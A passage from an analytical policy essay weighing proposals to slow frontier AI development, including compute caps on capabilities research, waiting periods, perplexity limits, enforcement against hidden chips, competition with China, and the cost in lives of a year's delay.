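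They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, by a year. We can check whether this is plausible. The group's forecasting model assumes that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. A company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would be left with the research compute it would otherwise have had about 17 months earlier:

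log(64 / 15) / log(2.8) ≈ 1.4 years

Research also depends on people and ideas, so a delay somewhat shorter than 17 months seems reasonable. But the date of the event being delayed is very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers entirely sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They moved the date earlier after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

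The forecast also assumes that AI's research judgment will improve as quickly on hard-to-check questions as on easy-to-check ones. When ronbodkin assumed slower improvement on the hard-to-check questions, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is longer than the delay the cap is supposed to produce.

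Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any detail of the scheme. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. The LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period's benefits last longer.

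### Would the extra time be enough?

| Measure | Estimated delay | A rule change that took about as long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | The American order against Fable 5 (3 days after release) |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the intelligence explosion | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | The American bank rescue of 2008 (18 days) |
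| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months | The European Commission's change to its draft guidelines (about 3 months) |
| A 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | An EU delegated act (7–10 months) |

Only the cap would give enough time for an ordinary revision procedure, and even a year is shorter than the 20 months it took to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, since they are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei proposes it only for models with significantly greater capabilities.

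A single delay helps lawmakers once, but they have to revise a compute threshold again and again. For that, progress has to stay slower. Suppose a regulator accepts a threshold that is wrong by up to a factor of two before each revision. The table shows how far the growth of algorithmic efficiency would have to slow:

| Time between revisions | Largest acceptable yearly gain | Share of today's pace, if the gain is now 3-fold | If it is now 10-fold |
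|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 95% | 45% |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 63% | 30% |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 32% | 15% |

If the EU revised its threshold continuously, it could almost keep up with today's pace of progress, on the cautious estimate. A legislature that acts every two years would need progress to slow by two-thirds or more. The slowdown Ball describes would not meet any of these targets, because he expects progress to be faster than it is now, but it might slow the growth of the gap between AI and the law.

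A mandatory slowdown would also require a rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the US government could impose one today with little preparation. But if it waited for a new statute, the law might come after the event it was meant to delay. California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement might also come too late, because an ordinary bill could not bring it into force before 2028.

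### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). In September, he had urged the companies to slow down voluntarily and argued for disciplining them through product liability instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

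It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies calling for a slowdown are serving their own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Constantin reported that Amodei has asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could easily use the agreement to protect their profits.

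But parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A waiting period would also set back the leading company most, since its competitors have no better model to hold back. The charge that the company is seeking protection would be much weaker if the government set the pace and outsiders checked it.

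Sacks's alternative also has problems. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which probably helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 for everyone. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

### Competition with China

If American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This would slow them only while they are behind.

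Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's more important advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore give up some research compute and still keep pace. It might lose less than expected, because safety failures have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release.

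The argument supports a mild cap better than a 15% one. If both companies now spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and only the American one accepts the cap, it ends up with less research compute than its competitor:

3.5 × 15 / 64 ≈ 0.8

A cap of about 18% would leave them level. The United States as a whole would still have about twice China's research compute under a 15% cap, but its companies do not pool their chips. Parrack's case also relies on export controls, which for four years let Chinese companies rent the chips they could not buy.

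Lifland goes further and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States and China would probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research immediately and use the time to negotiate. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but while keeping export controls, and he relies much less on an agreement.

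### Enforcement with fewer chips

A company can easily evade any limit on research by using computers that nobody monitors. Lifland argues that this applies to waiting periods as well as compute caps, since a company could run its new model on undeclared chips. Audited disclosure would therefore be useful for Amodei's plan too. Audits would still leave some room to cheat. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for means 6% of all the company's compute, a 15% cap could in practice be a 21% cap.

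Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous. About 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, about 1,100 of them could train an equally capable model two years later. If it grows tenfold each year, 100 could. Barnett expects governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips. They might enforce the limits he wants on efficiency research by interviewing researchers regularly, but interviews would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

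A cap on capabilities research slows the work that makes AI change faster than rules can be revised. The effect may be small, because about half of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed very little compute.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI well enough. Because this limits a result of training rather than the compute used, better algorithms would not make it obsolete as they do a compute threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help but could be gamed. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. The limit would also not cover improvements made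 after pre-training.

### What a year's delay would cost

The think tank IFP warns that slowing AI could postpone economic growth and cures for diseases. IFP would slow specific research only if it crossed a threshold of severe risk. Amodei also takes the harm of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

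A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost six million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion by more than:

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

This is a low bar for anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is at all likely, but the delay has to reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would reduce it much. In Gan's economic model, a company that moves compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing capabilities research. The best rule he tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage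 point. One point would still easily justify the six million deaths in the calculation above, but the true gain could be close to zero.

Gan's result depends on how quickly safety researchers can turn extra compute into knowledge, which nobody has measured well. It also requires customers to give up some of their service, whereas Dean and Larsen's scheme would give them more. Under a cap, a hospital could use today's models more cheaply while it waited for better ones.
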